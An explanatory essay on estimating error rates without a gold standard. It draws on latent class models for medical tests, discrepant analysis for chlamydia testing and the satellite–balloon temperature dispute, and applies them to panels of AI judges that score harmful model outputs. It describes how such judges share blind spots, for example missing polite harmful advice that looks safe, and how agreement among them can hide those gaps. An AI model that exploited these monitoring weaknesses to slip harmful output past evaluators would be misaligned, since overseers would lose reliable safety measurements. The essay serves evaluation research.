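A correlation can show that two measures have something in common, but it doesn't give the error rates that doctors need. A clinic that screens for tuberculosis wants to know how many infected people its test will miss, even if no method can establish for certain who is infected. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, note that about a third of medical articles evaluating diagnostic tests had no well-defined gold standard. Since the 1970s, statisticians have estimated error rates from the way several imperfect tests agree and disagree. An evaluator with three AI judges and no labels can do the same calculation, but the result depends on an assumption about how the judges' mistakes are related.

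### Sensitivity, specificity and prevalence

Sensitivity is the probability that a test is positive when the patient has the condition, and specificity is the probability that it is negative when the patient does not. Prevalence is the share of patients who have the condition. *Data coding and diagnostic accuracy models*, from the manual for the statistics program Stan, contrasts mammograms, which catch most breast cancers but raise many false alarms, with puncture biopsies, which miss more cancers but raise fewer false alarms.

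The manual also points out that people who sort items into categories play the same role as medical tests. AI judges do too. A judge's sensitivity is the share of harmful answers it flags, and its specificity is the share of safe answers it passes.

Without a gold standard, the simplest shortcut is to treat one test as correct. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, warn that this makes the other test look worse than it is. Suppose 30% of answers are harmful, and two judges each have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, with unrelated errors. Scored against the second judge, the first appears to have a sensitivity of 64% and a specificity of 84%, because most of the second judge's mistakes count as mistakes by the first.

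### Five anaesthetists and 45 patients

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate the error rates of several observers at once when nobody knows the right answers. Swartz, Haitovsky and colleagues reprint the 1979 data in *Bayesian identifiability and misclassification in multinomial data* (2004). Five anaesthetists read the forms of 45 patients and rated each patient's fitness for a general anaesthetic on a scale from 1 to 4. The first anaesthetist rated every form three times, some weeks apart, so each patient had seven ratings.

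Statisticians call the method latent class estimation, because it treats each patient's true category as a latent (hidden) class. It works in a loop:

1. Guess each patient's true category, for instance from the majority of the ratings.
2. Treat the guesses as true, and count how often each doctor puts patients of one category into another.
3. Use these error rates, and how common each category is, to recalculate the probability that each patient belongs to each category.
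4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

This loop is an example of the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which searches for the error rates that would make the observed ratings most probable. Unlike a majority vote, it gives more weight to observers who seem accurate, but it measures accuracy only by agreement with the consensus it has built up.

The loop can also assign far too high a probability to a category. Four of the seven ratings of patient 36 were 3s and the other three were 4s, yet the original analysis put the patient in category 4 with a probability of 1.00. Swartz and colleagues added mild assumptions about plausible error rates and got category 3 instead, with a probability between 0.60 and 0.98 depending on the assumptions. The loop had to estimate 63 numbers from 315 ratings. As Dawid and Skene acknowledged, it can also settle on a solution that is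 better than similar ones but may not be the best overall.

The model assumes conditional independence, meaning that among patients in the same true category, an error in one rating doesn't help predict an error in another. This assumption is doubtful for the three ratings by the same anaesthetist, who may well misread a form the same way a few weeks later. Repeated ratings by one AI judge have the same problem. On a benchmark with human labels, *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings by one language model carried only as much information as one or two independent ratings.

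### Why two judges are not enough and three can be

For yes/no verdicts, each judge adds two unknowns, its sensitivity and its specificity, and the prevalence adds one more. R judges can produce 2ᴿ patterns of verdicts. The frequencies of these patterns must add up to 100%, so the last one follows from the rest. Walter and Irwig compare the two counts:

| Judges | Unknowns (2R + 1) | Independent frequencies (2ᴿ − 1) |
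|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 15 |

With two judges there are five unknowns and only three frequencies, so very different explanations can fit the same data. Suppose both judges flag 19.9% of answers, each flags another 11.1% alone, and neither flags the remaining 57.9%. Even if we assume that the judges are equally accurate, all three rows below fit (after rounding). A third judge of the same accuracy would tell them apart:

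| Prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity | Both judges flag | All three judges would flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 95% | 85% | 19.9% | 17.5% |
| 30% | 80% | 90% | 19.9% | 15.4% |
| 40% | 70% | 95% | 19.9% | 13.9% |

Now suppose the middle row is true and the three judges label 100,000 answers. Their verdicts form eight patterns, which fall into four rows because the judges are equally accurate:

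| Who flags the answer | Harmful | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 15,360 | 70 | 15,430 |
| Two judges (each of three patterns) | 3,840 | 630 | 4,470 |
| One judge (each of three patterns) | 960 | 5,670 | 6,630 |
| Nobody | 240 | 51,030 | 51,270 |

The evaluator sees only the last column, but can work back from it. Each judge flags a share p = 0.31 of the answers, and any two judges both flag 0.199. If their verdicts were unrelated, two judges would both flag p² = 0.0961, so the excess is

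c = 0.199 − 0.0961 = 0.1029

The corresponding quantity for three judges, using the 0.1543 that all of them flag, is

t = 0.1543 − 3p × 0.199 + 2p³ = 0.0288

Write θ for the prevalence and J for sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect judge. If the judges' errors are conditionally independent, then

c = θ(1 − θ)J² and t = θ(1 − θ)(1 − 2θ)J³

Dividing t by c gives (1 − 2θ)J = 0.28. Then J² = (t/c)² + 4c = 0.49, so J is 0.7 and θ is 0.3. The false-alarm rate is p − θJ = 0.10, so the specificity is 90% and the sensitivity is 0.10 + 0.70 = 80%. The evaluator has recovered all the values without any labels. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) uses the two-way and three-way associations in this way to derive formulas for three tests.

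But J could also be −0.7, with a prevalence of 70%, sensitivity of 10% and specificity of 20%, and the fit would be just as good. This solution has the same two groups of answers, with the labels "harmful" and "safe" swapped. Hui and Walter rule it out by assuming that the established test is better than chance. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which fits the Dawid-Skene model to AI judges, picks the solution that agrees with the majority vote. Both choices require some prior trust in the tests or judges.

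In an example from Walter and Irwig, three experienced readers examined chest X-rays of 1,692 men from asbestos mines and mills for thickening of the lining around the lungs. All three saw it in 34 men, and none saw it in 1,513. The model estimated that 5.4% of the men had the condition and that the readers missed 23.5%, 35.6% and 25.1% of those cases. These miss rates have large standard errors, 11 to 17 percentage points, because only about 90 men had the condition, so an evaluator of rare harms would need a very large sample.

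The second reader looks the least accurate, but Walter and Irwig note that this could be because the first and third readers tended to make the same mistakes. An AI judge could similarly score badly because the other two judges come from the same company and share errors that it doesn't make.

### Two tests in two populations

Hui and Walter showed that two tests are enough to estimate accuracy without a gold standard if both are given to two groups of people. If each test is equally accurate in both groups, there are six unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and two prevalences. Each group supplies three independent frequencies, so there are as many frequencies as unknowns. The prevalences must differ, or the second group adds no new information.

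Their example compares two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test, in 555 people from a school district in the southern United States and 1,322 people from a study at a Missouri sanatorium. The model estimated prevalence at 2.7% in the first group and 71.7% in the second, and estimated that the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of cases and the Tine test 3.1%. The sanatorium researchers had also given both tests to 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been confirmed by laboratory culture. Among those patients, the Mantoux test missed 3.0% and the Tine test 3.3%. The match is encouraging, but it doesn't check the estimates of false alarms, because all 362 patients had the disease.

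Hui and Walter write that it is reasonable to assume conditional independence when two tests, such as an X-ray and a blood test, have "unrelated bases". Two skin tests don't meet that standard very well.

To use this design with AI judges, an evaluator would need two sets of answers with different rates of harm, which are easy to find, for instance from a cautious model and a careless one. Each judge would also have to be equally accurate on both sets, but the judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* did better on some models' answers than on others'.

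### A blind spot that all three judges share

The three judges in the earlier example rated 100,000 answers, of which 30,000 were harmful. Some harmful answers, such as polite, confident investment tips like the one the 63-year-old woman received, might look harmless to all three judges. If a tenth do, each judge flags those 3,000 answers only at its false-alarm rate of 10%. It still flags 80% of the other harmful answers, so its true sensitivity is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 10% = 73%.

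All three judges now flag 13,897 answers, each pair flags 4,113 that the third judge passes, each judge alone flags 6,777, and all three pass 53,433. The same calculation as before gives a prevalence of 27%, a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. These estimates fit the counts perfectly, but the true prevalence is 30% and the true sensitivity is 73%.

Conditional independence fails because a harmful answer that one judge passes is more likely to be a disguised one, which the other judges will probably pass too. This failure is undetectable from the verdicts because disguised answers produce the same patterns as safe ones, so the model counts them as safe.

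The error is largest for the 53,433 answers that every judge passed, which are the ones an evaluator would be most confident are harmless. The model estimates that 216 of them are harmful, but the real number is 2,403, about eleven times as many.

Adding more judges would not help if they all shared a blind spot. With four or more judges there are more frequencies than unknowns, so an evaluator can test whether the model fits. Walter and Irwig describe such tests and warn that they may have low power, meaning they often miss real problems. Here the test could not detect the blind spot, because the data would fit the model perfectly with any number of judges.

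Judges can also share errors when no harm is disguised. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* gives two common causes of shared errors in medicine: tests that work in a similar way, and diseases that are easier to detect when they are severe. If judges catch 95% of blatant harms and 65% of borderline ones, and the two are equally common, their sensitivity is still 80%. But with three judges, the model estimates a sensitivity of 86% and a prevalence of 26%, when the true prevalence is 30%. The model again fits the data perfectly, although in this case a fourth judge could in principle reveal the problem.

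### Different explanations for the same verdicts

Statisticians can write models that allow for shared errors, but they have to choose a form for the dependence between those errors. Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, examined the effects of that choice. According to the National Institutes of Health's summary, the estimates are sensitive to it, yet it is generally "nearly impossible" to tell competing models apart. *Latent Class Analysis*, which reviews this work for tests of the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, adds that telling them apart is typically very difficult with ten or fewer tests.

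The verdicts from the blind-spot example show how this can happen. All three of these explanations fit them exactly:

| Explanation | Prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judges' errors are independent | 27% | 80% | 90% |
| A tenth of the harmful answers look harmless | 30% | 73% | 90% |
| A tenth of the answers that look harmful are harmless | 24% | 80% | 88% |

The last row could describe judges that flag pharmacists' warnings because the warnings mention overdoses. Someone has to read the answers to choose between the rows.

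Some researchers have tried to model the dependence between AI judges, as in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026). *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) instead drops the independence assumption, on the grounds that language models share training data and alignment procedures. Without that assumption, the judges' verdicts generally narrow the answer to a range of values rather than a single estimate.

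### Which category the model has found

In all three rows of the table, the verdicts divide the answers into the same two groups, those that look harmful to the judges and those that don't. Latent class estimation finds whatever distinction best explains why the tests agree, and the researcher names it. If three judges react to alarming words, the model will estimate the prevalence of alarming words, and each judge's "sensitivity" will be its ability to detect them.

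The tuberculosis example has a version of this problem. Both skin tests detect an immune reaction to proteins from the bacteria, and a person can have that reaction without being ill. The 2.7% in the school district is therefore better read as the share of people who react than the share who have the disease. A doctor could know that share precisely and still not know how many people needed treatment.

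*Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* concludes that researchers must clearly define the disease in clinical terms and know how it produces each test result before they can interpret the estimates clinically. Someone evaluating AI judges would similarly need a definition of harm and a reason to think that harmful content causes the judges' flags, as the causal account of validity requires.

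### Retesting only the disagreements

The older test for chlamydia, a sexually transmitted infection, is to grow the bacteria in a culture. Culture rarely gives a false positive but misses many infections. Newer tests that amplify the bacteria's DNA found some of these infections, but a comparison with culture counted each one as a false positive. Laboratories therefore used a third method to retest the samples on which the new test and culture disagreed, and took its result as correct. This procedure, called discrepant analysis, became the subject of a dispute, though it seemed a sensible way to improve an imperfect reference.

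Its supporters argued that it was unfair to penalise a new test for finding real infections. Critics replied that the new test's own results helped decide which samples got a second look. An invented example with 1,000 women shows that both had a point. The new test has a true sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, while culture has a sensitivity of 70% and never gives a false positive:

| Positive result | Infected | Not infected |
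|---|---|---|
| Both tests | 56 | 0 |
| New test only | 24 | 45 |
| Culture only | 14 | 0 |
| Neither test | 6 | 855 |

With culture as the standard, the new test's estimated sensitivity is correct at 80%, but its estimated specificity is too low at 92.6%. If a perfect third method then settles the 83 disagreements between the two tests, the specificity estimate rises to the correct 95.0%, but the sensitivity estimate rises to 85.1%, which is too high. This happens because six infected women tested negative on both tests, so the third method never checked them.

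In this procedure, a retest can raise the new test's measured sensitivity and specificity but never lower them. It turns an apparent error into a correct result if the third method agrees with the new test, and changes nothing if the third method agrees with culture. The bias gets worse when the third method makes the same errors as the new test. If the third method wrongly confirmed 15 of the 45 false alarms, the new test would appear to have a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 97%, both too high.

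In *Prevalence of Chlamydia infection among women visiting a gynaecology outpatient department*, retesting the disagreements raised a DNA test's specificity from 88.6% to 93.6% and its sensitivity from 93.6% to 94.5%. Much of that increase may be a real correction, but the procedure can't show how much. *Comparing urine samples and cervical swabs for Chlamydia testing* avoided this problem by applying latent class analysis to all the results from 603 patients, but this again raises the question of whether the tests' errors were independent.

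An evaluator who asks people to read only the answers on which two AI judges disagree is doing discrepant analysis. Terman and colleagues did something similar when they investigated the children on whom the Stanford test and the teachers disagreed. In the blind-spot example, reviewing every disagreement would still miss the 2,403 harmful answers that all three judges passed.

### What a few verified cases add

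The best remedy is to verify some cases, including some on which the tests agree. In a follow-up study, Albert and Dodd considered studies that have the gold standard for only a fraction of patients. According to the National Institutes of Health, having it for even a small percentage made the estimates of diagnostic error insensitive to the assumed form of dependence between the tests.

The blind-spot example shows why so few labels can be enough. Suppose people label 500 answers chosen at random from those that every judge passed. If the model were right, they would find about two harmful answers. Instead they will find about 22, far too many to be chance. Correcting for this group alone raises the estimated prevalence from 27% to about 29%, and labels from the other groups would supply most of the remaining correction. This only works if the labellers can recognise the harm that the judges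 missed. If they also think the investment tips are harmless, their labels will seem to confirm the model's mistaken estimate.

Labels can also replace a missing judge. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) combined two AI classifiers of code comments with the Dawid-Skene method. With only two classifiers, many solutions fit equally well and the result depends on the starting values, so the researchers set those from 400 human labels. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* recommends using a small labelled sample to check how well a model separates the two categories before fitting without labels. If the model gets the categories the wrong way round, the unlabelled fit will reverse the ranking of items.

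Even without labels, latent class estimation can be better than the usual alternative of treating an imperfect test as a gold standard. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, a simulation study, found that it was still much better when it wrongly assumed independence, although that assumption biased the estimates. The same is true in the blind-spot example, where the judges' true sensitivity is 73%, the latent class estimate is 80%, and scoring one judge against another gives 62%.

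A model of how the tests' errors are related is also more credible when it follows from how the tests work. A radiologist can explain why an X-ray and a blood test should fail on different patients. There is no similar reason to expect three language models with the same rubric to fail on different cases, but an evaluator could replace one of them with a judge that works differently. For medical advice, this could be a program that looks up each dose in a pharmacy database. The program could misread a unit, but a reassuring tone would not affect it.

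## Satellite and balloon temperature records: agreement despite errors in both

Weather balloons and satellites measure air temperature in very different ways, so one would expect them to fail for different reasons. But in the 1990s both records contained a false cooling trend of roughly a tenth of a degree per decade, about as large as the warming scientists were looking for. Both showed almost no warming of the lower atmosphere, and the scientists behind the satellite record offered this agreement as evidence that their record was accurate.

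### Two records that matched

Weather balloons, launched once or twice a day, carry a thermometer and a radio transmitter, together called a radiosonde. Satellites measure air temperature from a distance, using a microwave sounding unit to detect microwaves from oxygen in the atmosphere, which grow stronger as the air warms. Both systems were built for weather forecasting, which can tolerate small, slowly growing errors that would ruin a measurement of climate.

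Roy Spencer of NASA and John Christy of the University of Alabama in Huntsville (UAH) published the first satellite temperature trends in 1990. Their paper *Precision and radiosonde validation of satellite gridpoint temperature anomalies. Part II* (1992) reported that the lower atmosphere warmed by 0.039°C per decade between 1979 and 1990. Correlations between local monthly satellite and balloon readings ranged from below 0.8 in the tropical west Pacific to about 0.95 at high latitudes. By 1995 the satellite trend was −0.05°C per decade, while surface thermometers showed warming of about 0.13°C per decade. Some people took the gap as a reason to doubt climate models, or to doubt that the surface was warming at all.

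Two other climate scientists, James Hurrell and Kevin Trenberth, argued in 1997 that joining the data from successive satellites had created a false trend. In *How accurate are satellite 'thermometers'?*, Christy, Spencer and Braswell (1997) replied that comparisons with independent balloon measurements showed the satellite temperatures had "excellent long-term accuracy".

A high correlation is weak support for that claim, because most of the correlation comes from short-term swings such as El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. Suppose two records have the same yearly swings, with a standard deviation of 0.2°C and no trend, but one also has a false trend of 0.1°C per decade. After 20 years their correlation will still be about 0.96. Santer, Wigley and colleagues (2005) note in *Amplification of Surface Temperature Trends and Variability in the Tropical Atmosphere* that small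 errors in the adjustments to the real data hardly affect monthly and yearly variation but can greatly distort a trend over decades.

### Falling satellites

In 1998 Frank Wentz and Matthias Schabel, of the California company Remote Sensing Systems (RSS), noticed an inconsistency within the satellite data. The data showed a layer centred about 3.5 km up cooling by 0.17°C per decade relative to one centred about 7 km up, although the same instruments had measured both. Balloon data showed no such difference.

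The satellites do not measure the lower layer directly. Spencer and Christy calculated its temperature from two views, one looking nearly straight down (T_N) and one at a slant (T_L):

T = 4T_N − 3T_L

In the tropics, T_N rose by 0.05°C per decade and T_L by 0.10. The formula turns these trends into a cooling of 0.10°C per decade, close to the published 0.11.

Wentz and Schabel traced the problem to the satellites' altitude. Thin air at the top of the atmosphere slows a satellite, and over 17 years the orbits had sunk by about 20 km in total. From a lower orbit, the slanted view meets the Earth at a steeper angle and picks up slightly more radiation from warmer air near the ground. This added a false warming of 0.052°C per decade to T_L but only 0.008 to T_N, so the error in the result was

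4 × 0.008 − 3 × 0.052 = −0.124°C per decade

Removing it changed the global trend for 1979–95 from −0.05 to +0.07. The timing of the cooling independently supported the explanation. Satellites sink faster when the sun is active, and the lower layer had cooled relative to the upper one mainly in 1979–83 and 1989–92, when solar activity was high.

The correction made the satellite record match the balloons less well. Before it, both records had shown a trend of about −0.05. Afterwards the satellites showed +0.07, compared with −0.02 for balloon data weighted to resemble what the satellites measure. The gap was within the margins of error, but anyone judging the correction by its agreement with the balloons would have counted the gap against it. The National Center for Public Policy Research's *Study Challenging Validity of Satellite Global Temperature Data Flawed* (1998), a statement from an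 American advocacy group, relied on such agreement when it argued that the two sets of measurements "should have diverged" if the satellite data were significantly wrong, which follows only if the balloon data were right.

### Measurements that moved into the evening

Each satellite was supposed to cross the equator at the same local time every day, but the orbits drifted. NOAA-11, an American weather satellite, crossed at about 1:30 in the afternoon in 1988 and at almost 5:30 by 1995. According to Newswise, its successor NOAA-14 had drifted from 1:30 to about 8:00 by 2005. The ground and the air cool towards evening, so a satellite that measures later each year records a false cooling trend. Christy's team estimated this effect by comparing the left and right edges of each scan, where the local time differs slightly.

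Christy, Spencer and colleagues (2003), in *Error Estimates of Version 5.0 of MSU–AMSU Bulk Atmospheric Temperatures*, refined this correction and reported a trend of +0.06 ± 0.05°C per decade for 1979 to early 2002. They had used overlaps between satellites to estimate one of the corrections, so they acknowledged that the agreement between satellites was "in some sense contrived" and used balloons as an independent check. At Minqin in China, a station with unusually consistent equipment, the balloon trend was 0.48 and the satellite trend 0.47. A university press release on SpaceRef, *Comparing satellite & balloon climate data corroborates slower rate of global warming*, presented the wider comparison as corroboration and quoted Christy as saying that the trends "agreed so well it was difficult to estimate the error bars".

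Two years later, Carl Mears and Wentz of RSS found that UAH's drift correction had the wrong sign, so it added to the false cooling it was meant to remove. The Swiss Academy of Sciences summary *Discrepancies between surface and lower troposphere temperature trends resolved* gives UAH's trend after the repair as 0.12°C per decade. RSS's figure was 0.19, and two other analyses gave 0.20 and 0.24.

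RealClimate's *More satellite stuff* (2005), a post on a climate scientists' blog, covers the exchange of letters that followed the discovery of the error. Christy and Spencer admitted the error. Mears and Wentz dated it to 1998, when UAH revised its data in response to the discovery that satellites' orbits were falling. A comment from one of the blog's writers explains that the trend barely moved in that revision because UAH had made two large changes in opposite directions, the second of them mistaken.

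Christy and Spencer argued in their letter that American balloon data supported the repaired version of their satellite record. Steven Sherwood and John Lanzante, who study balloon records, objected that Christy and Spencer had claimed the same support for the previous version. If the balloon data agreed with the satellite record both before and after a repair that raised its trend by about half, the comparison was not sensitive enough to validate either version.

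### Thermometers heated by the sun

The balloon record also had errors, because sunlight warms a radiosonde's sensor above the temperature of the surrounding air, by several degrees in some designs. Manufacturers improved the sensors and corrections over the years, so this false warmth shrank, which made the atmosphere appear to cool.

Sherwood, Lanzante and Meyer (2005), in *Radiosonde Daytime Biases and Late-20th Century Warming*, measured the effect by comparing day and night readings. The real difference between day and night temperatures is small high above the ground, and they calculated that it could not have changed by more than about 0.02°C per decade. In the tropical upper troposphere (the troposphere is the atmosphere's lowest layer), daytime readings were about 0.5°C warmer than night readings around 1971, but most of that difference had gone by the late 1990s. A real change that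 large in the sun's heating of the air should have changed the average temperature there by 10 to 20 degrees.

They also checked whether stations that launched balloons only by day had the same problem. If so, temperature readings from those stations should have cooled more, relative to satellite readings at the same places, than readings from stations that also launched at night. In the tropics the extra cooling was 0.13°C per decade, close to the predicted 0.12. The check relied on UAH's satellite data, but an error in the overall satellite trend would largely cancel out, because the check used only the difference between the two groups of stations.

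The table shows how each correction changed the trend, in degrees Celsius per decade. The first figure for the drift correction comes from RealClimate's statement that the correction raised the trend by about 50%.

| Correction | Region and period | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites: falling orbits | Globe, 1979–95 | −0.05 | +0.07 |
| Satellites: falling orbits | Tropics, 1979–95 | −0.11 | +0.01 |
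| UAH satellites: time of observation | Globe, from 1979 | about +0.08 | +0.12 |
| Balloons: solar heating | Tropics, 1979–97 | −0.02 | +0.14 |
| Balloons: solar heating | Northern mid and high latitudes, 1979–97 | +0.10 | +0.14 |
| Balloons: solar heating | Southern mid and high latitudes, 1979–97 | −0.07 | +0.01 |

The corrected balloon trends are less certain than the table suggests, because Sherwood and colleagues corrected only for solar heating. Earlier efforts to clean the balloon data had hardly changed the trends in the troposphere, so another error might have been cancelling the solar heating error, though Sherwood and colleagues thought that unlikely. The IPCC (2007), the United Nations panel that assesses climate research, accepted that the global balloon record probably contained a false cooling of around 0.1°C per decade.

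Many of the hundreds of balloon stations probably shared the solar error, so they provided fewer separate checks than they had seemed to. In 1979–97, 79% of the stations had a statistically significant trend in the difference between day and night temperatures. Adding more stations of the same kind would have made the average more precise without removing the shared error.

### What the satellite groups still dispute

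The U.S. Climate Change Science Program's *Temperature Trends in the Lower Atmosphere* (2006), an official assessment whose authors included Christy, Spencer, Mears and Wentz, concluded that the large global discrepancy between surface and atmospheric warming "no longer exists" because scientists had found and corrected errors in both the satellite and balloon records. This revised the conclusion of two major reviews, from 2000 and 2001, that the surface really was warming faster than the air above it.

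Nearly all climate models predicted more warming in the tropical troposphere than at the surface, but most observational records showed the opposite. The assessment favoured observational errors as the explanation but left the question open. Before UAH's repair, Santer and colleagues found that the UAH and RSS trends for the tropical lower troposphere in 1979–99 differed by about 0.13°C per decade, mainly because the groups corrected differently for drifting observation times.

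The repair did not end the dispute. Christy, Norris and colleagues (2007), in *Tropospheric temperature change since 1979 from tropical radiosonde and satellite measurements*, put the tropical trend at +0.05 ± 0.07, compared with +0.13 at the surface. They argued that RSS's data contained a false jump in warmth around 1992, when a new satellite's readings entered the record. In 2018, UAH's trend for the middle of the tropical troposphere was lower than those in the other satellite records, which ranged from +0.13 to +0.17. Unlike UAH, the other groups kept all the data from NOAA-14, the satellite that had drifted into the evening. All the groups start from largely the same raw measurements, so agreement between them would not be independent confirmation either.

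### When agreement is evidence

The American philosopher C. I. Lewis gave the classic argument for trusting agreement in *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation* (1946). If several fairly unreliable witnesses independently tell the same detailed story, their reports together can make it very probable, even if each alone is weak evidence, because so many people are unlikely to invent the same details by chance. Lewis used the argument to defend our trust in memory.

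Suppose there are 100 equally likely suspects. Each witness names the culprit 10% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other 99 at random. If one witness names Smith, the probability that Smith did it is 10%. If a second witness independently names Smith, it rises to 55%, and if a third does too, it rises to 93%.

Laurence BonJour held in 1985 that enough agreement between independent witnesses could support a story even if no witness was credible alone. Erik Olsson argues in *Against Coherence* (2005) that this is wrong, and the example shows why. If two witnesses pick names at random from all 100 suspects, both will name Smith once in 10,000 cases whether or not he is guilty, so their agreement leaves the probability of his guilt at 1%. The probability also doesn't change when a second witness, even a credible one, merely repeats what the first one said. Agreement therefore makes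 a story more likely to be true only if each witness is somewhat credible and they are independent enough of each other.

AI judges usually give one of two verdicts, which makes accidental agreement much easier than with 100 suspects. Suppose 200 of 1,000 items are harmful, a prior chance of 20%, and each judge flags 80% of harmful items and 20% of harmless ones. The first judge flags 160 harmful and 160 harmless items, so one flag raises the chance of harm to 50%. How much a second flag adds depends on the second judge:

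| Second judge | Harmful items with two flags | Harmless items with two flags | Chance of harm after two flags | Items on which the judges disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally accurate, independent errors | 128 | 32 | 80% | 320 |
| Copies the first judge half the time, otherwise independent | 144 | 96 | 60% | 160 |
| Always agrees with the first judge | 160 | 160 | 50% | 0 |
| Flags half of all items at random | 80 | 80 | 50% | 500 |

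The first row assumes conditional independence, the assumption used to estimate the error rates of medical tests. Even if it holds, two flags are much weaker evidence of harm when harm is rare. If only 2.6% of items were harmful, as in the earlier example of raw agreement, two independent flags would raise the chance of harm to 30%.

In the first three rows, both judges are equally accurate, but their overall agreement rate rises from 68% to 84% to 100%. The more often they agree, the less evidence a second flag adds. Judges that are independent and very accurate also agree often, so the rate alone doesn't show whether the judges are independent. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), and Olsson, in his book, showed more generally that no measure of how well a set of reports fits together can guarantee that a better fit makes the reports more likely to be true,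 even when the witnesses are independent and equally reliable.

Satellites and balloons met the independence condition fairly well, because the satellites' sinking orbits had no connection to sunlight warming the balloons' sensors. The two errors had similar sizes and the same sign largely by chance, and such a coincidence is not very unlikely. If the errors in two trends are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.1°C per decade, the trends will still fall within 0.05°C per decade of each other about 28% of the time. With a standard deviation of only 0.02, they would do so about 92% of the time. Someone who initially considered these two standard deviations equally likely should have become about 77% confident in the smaller one after seeing the match. The agreement was real evidence of accuracy, but it was too weak to justify dismissing specific evidence of an error.

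### What disagreement reveals

As with Regnault's mercury thermometers, if two instruments give different values for the same quantity, at least one is wrong, but they can also agree when both are wrong. In the table's first row, the two judges make 400 errors between them, and 320 of these show up as disagreements. In the second row, only 160 of the 400 show up, and in the third row none do.

A disagreement doesn't show which judge is wrong. If two equally accurate, independent judges disagree on an item, their verdicts cancel out and the chance of harm returns to 20%. But the disagreement does show an investigator where to look. Wentz and Schabel started from inconsistent trends in two layers of air, and Sherwood and colleagues from a gap between daytime and night-time readings that shrank more than atmospheric changes could explain. Each mismatch had a pattern that pointed to its cause,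 such as a faster fall in satellite altitude during years of high solar activity.

Disagreement between two instruments shows that at least one is wrong only if both measure the same thing. The surface and the air several kilometres above it can warm at different rates, so the gap between surface and satellite trends did not by itself prove an error. Two AI judges can likewise disagree without either being wrong if one scores physical danger and the other scores offence.

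Researchers also risk missing errors if they investigate only the disagreements they find troubling. Much of the scrutiny of the satellite record came from people who thought it showed too little warming, so errors that exaggerated the warming might have attracted less attention. UAH's search for false warming in RSS's data helped offset this imbalance. The major corrections were also based on evidence such as satellite altitudes and the difference between day and night, not just on the answer researchers expected.

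An evaluator with only one AI judge can look for similar contradictions by having it score pairs of texts whose relative harm is already known. For example, complete instructions for making a poison should never get a lower harm score than the first half of the same instructions.

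## Panels of AI judges and their shared errors

Evaluators who do not trust a single AI judge often use a panel, in which several models score the same output and a majority vote or an average decides the verdict. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), which tests a safety patch for openly downloadable models, gives a practical reason to use a panel. Its main results use the majority vote of three judges, but when the researchers rescored the same answers with only one, some models that had seemed to become safer seemed to become less safe, or the reverse.

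The mathematical argument for panels dates from 1785, when the French mathematician Condorcet showed that a majority vote on a yes/no question becomes more accurate as the number of voters grows, provided that they decide independently and each is right more than half of the time. If each judge is right 70% of the time, the majority vote of three such judges would be right 78% of the time, and that of nine would be right 90% of the time. Models from different companies have different designs and training data, so evaluators hope that they will make different mistakes.

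### Nine judges worth about two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this hope on nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, they had to say whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. In AlphaNLI, they chose the better of two explanations. Each item had labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the most common label as correct.

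Kohli calculated the correlation between the errors of each pair of judges. The correlation is 1 if both judges are wrong on exactly the same items. On MNLI, the average over the 36 pairs was 0.391.

A formula from survey statistics, where people in the same household tend to give similar answers, converts this correlation into a number of votes. Suppose that k judges' errors each have variance σ², and that the correlation between any two judges is ρ. The variance of the panel's average error is then

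(σ² / k) × (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

For n independent judges it would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the effective number of votes:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

More judges of the same kind would hardly help, because the effective number of independent votes, n, can never exceed 1/ρ, which is about 2.6. A hundred judges with this correlation would be equivalent to 2.5 independent votes.

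To estimate what the correlation cost, Kohli simulated nine judges with the same individual error rates but independent errors. The table compares their predicted accuracy with the real results, including those on RewardBench, where the judges chose the better of two chatbot answers:

| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge | Independent panel (predicted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
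| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel fell short of the prediction by 7 to 22 percentage points, and it beat the best single judge only once, by 0.2 points. Rewording the instructions barely changed the effective number of votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered that number to 1.94, because their errors became more alike.

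Some items are hard for everyone, which makes judges' errors correlate even if the judges have nothing else in common. Kohli allowed for this by simulating easy, medium and hard items separately, with difficulty measured by how much people disagreed. Difficulty explained only 6.8% of the shortfall on MNLI. With ten levels instead of three, it explained between 13% and 34%, depending on the dataset. Some items may also be easy for people but hard for language models in general. This method counts errors on those items as shared, which is right for an evaluator who relies on the panel.

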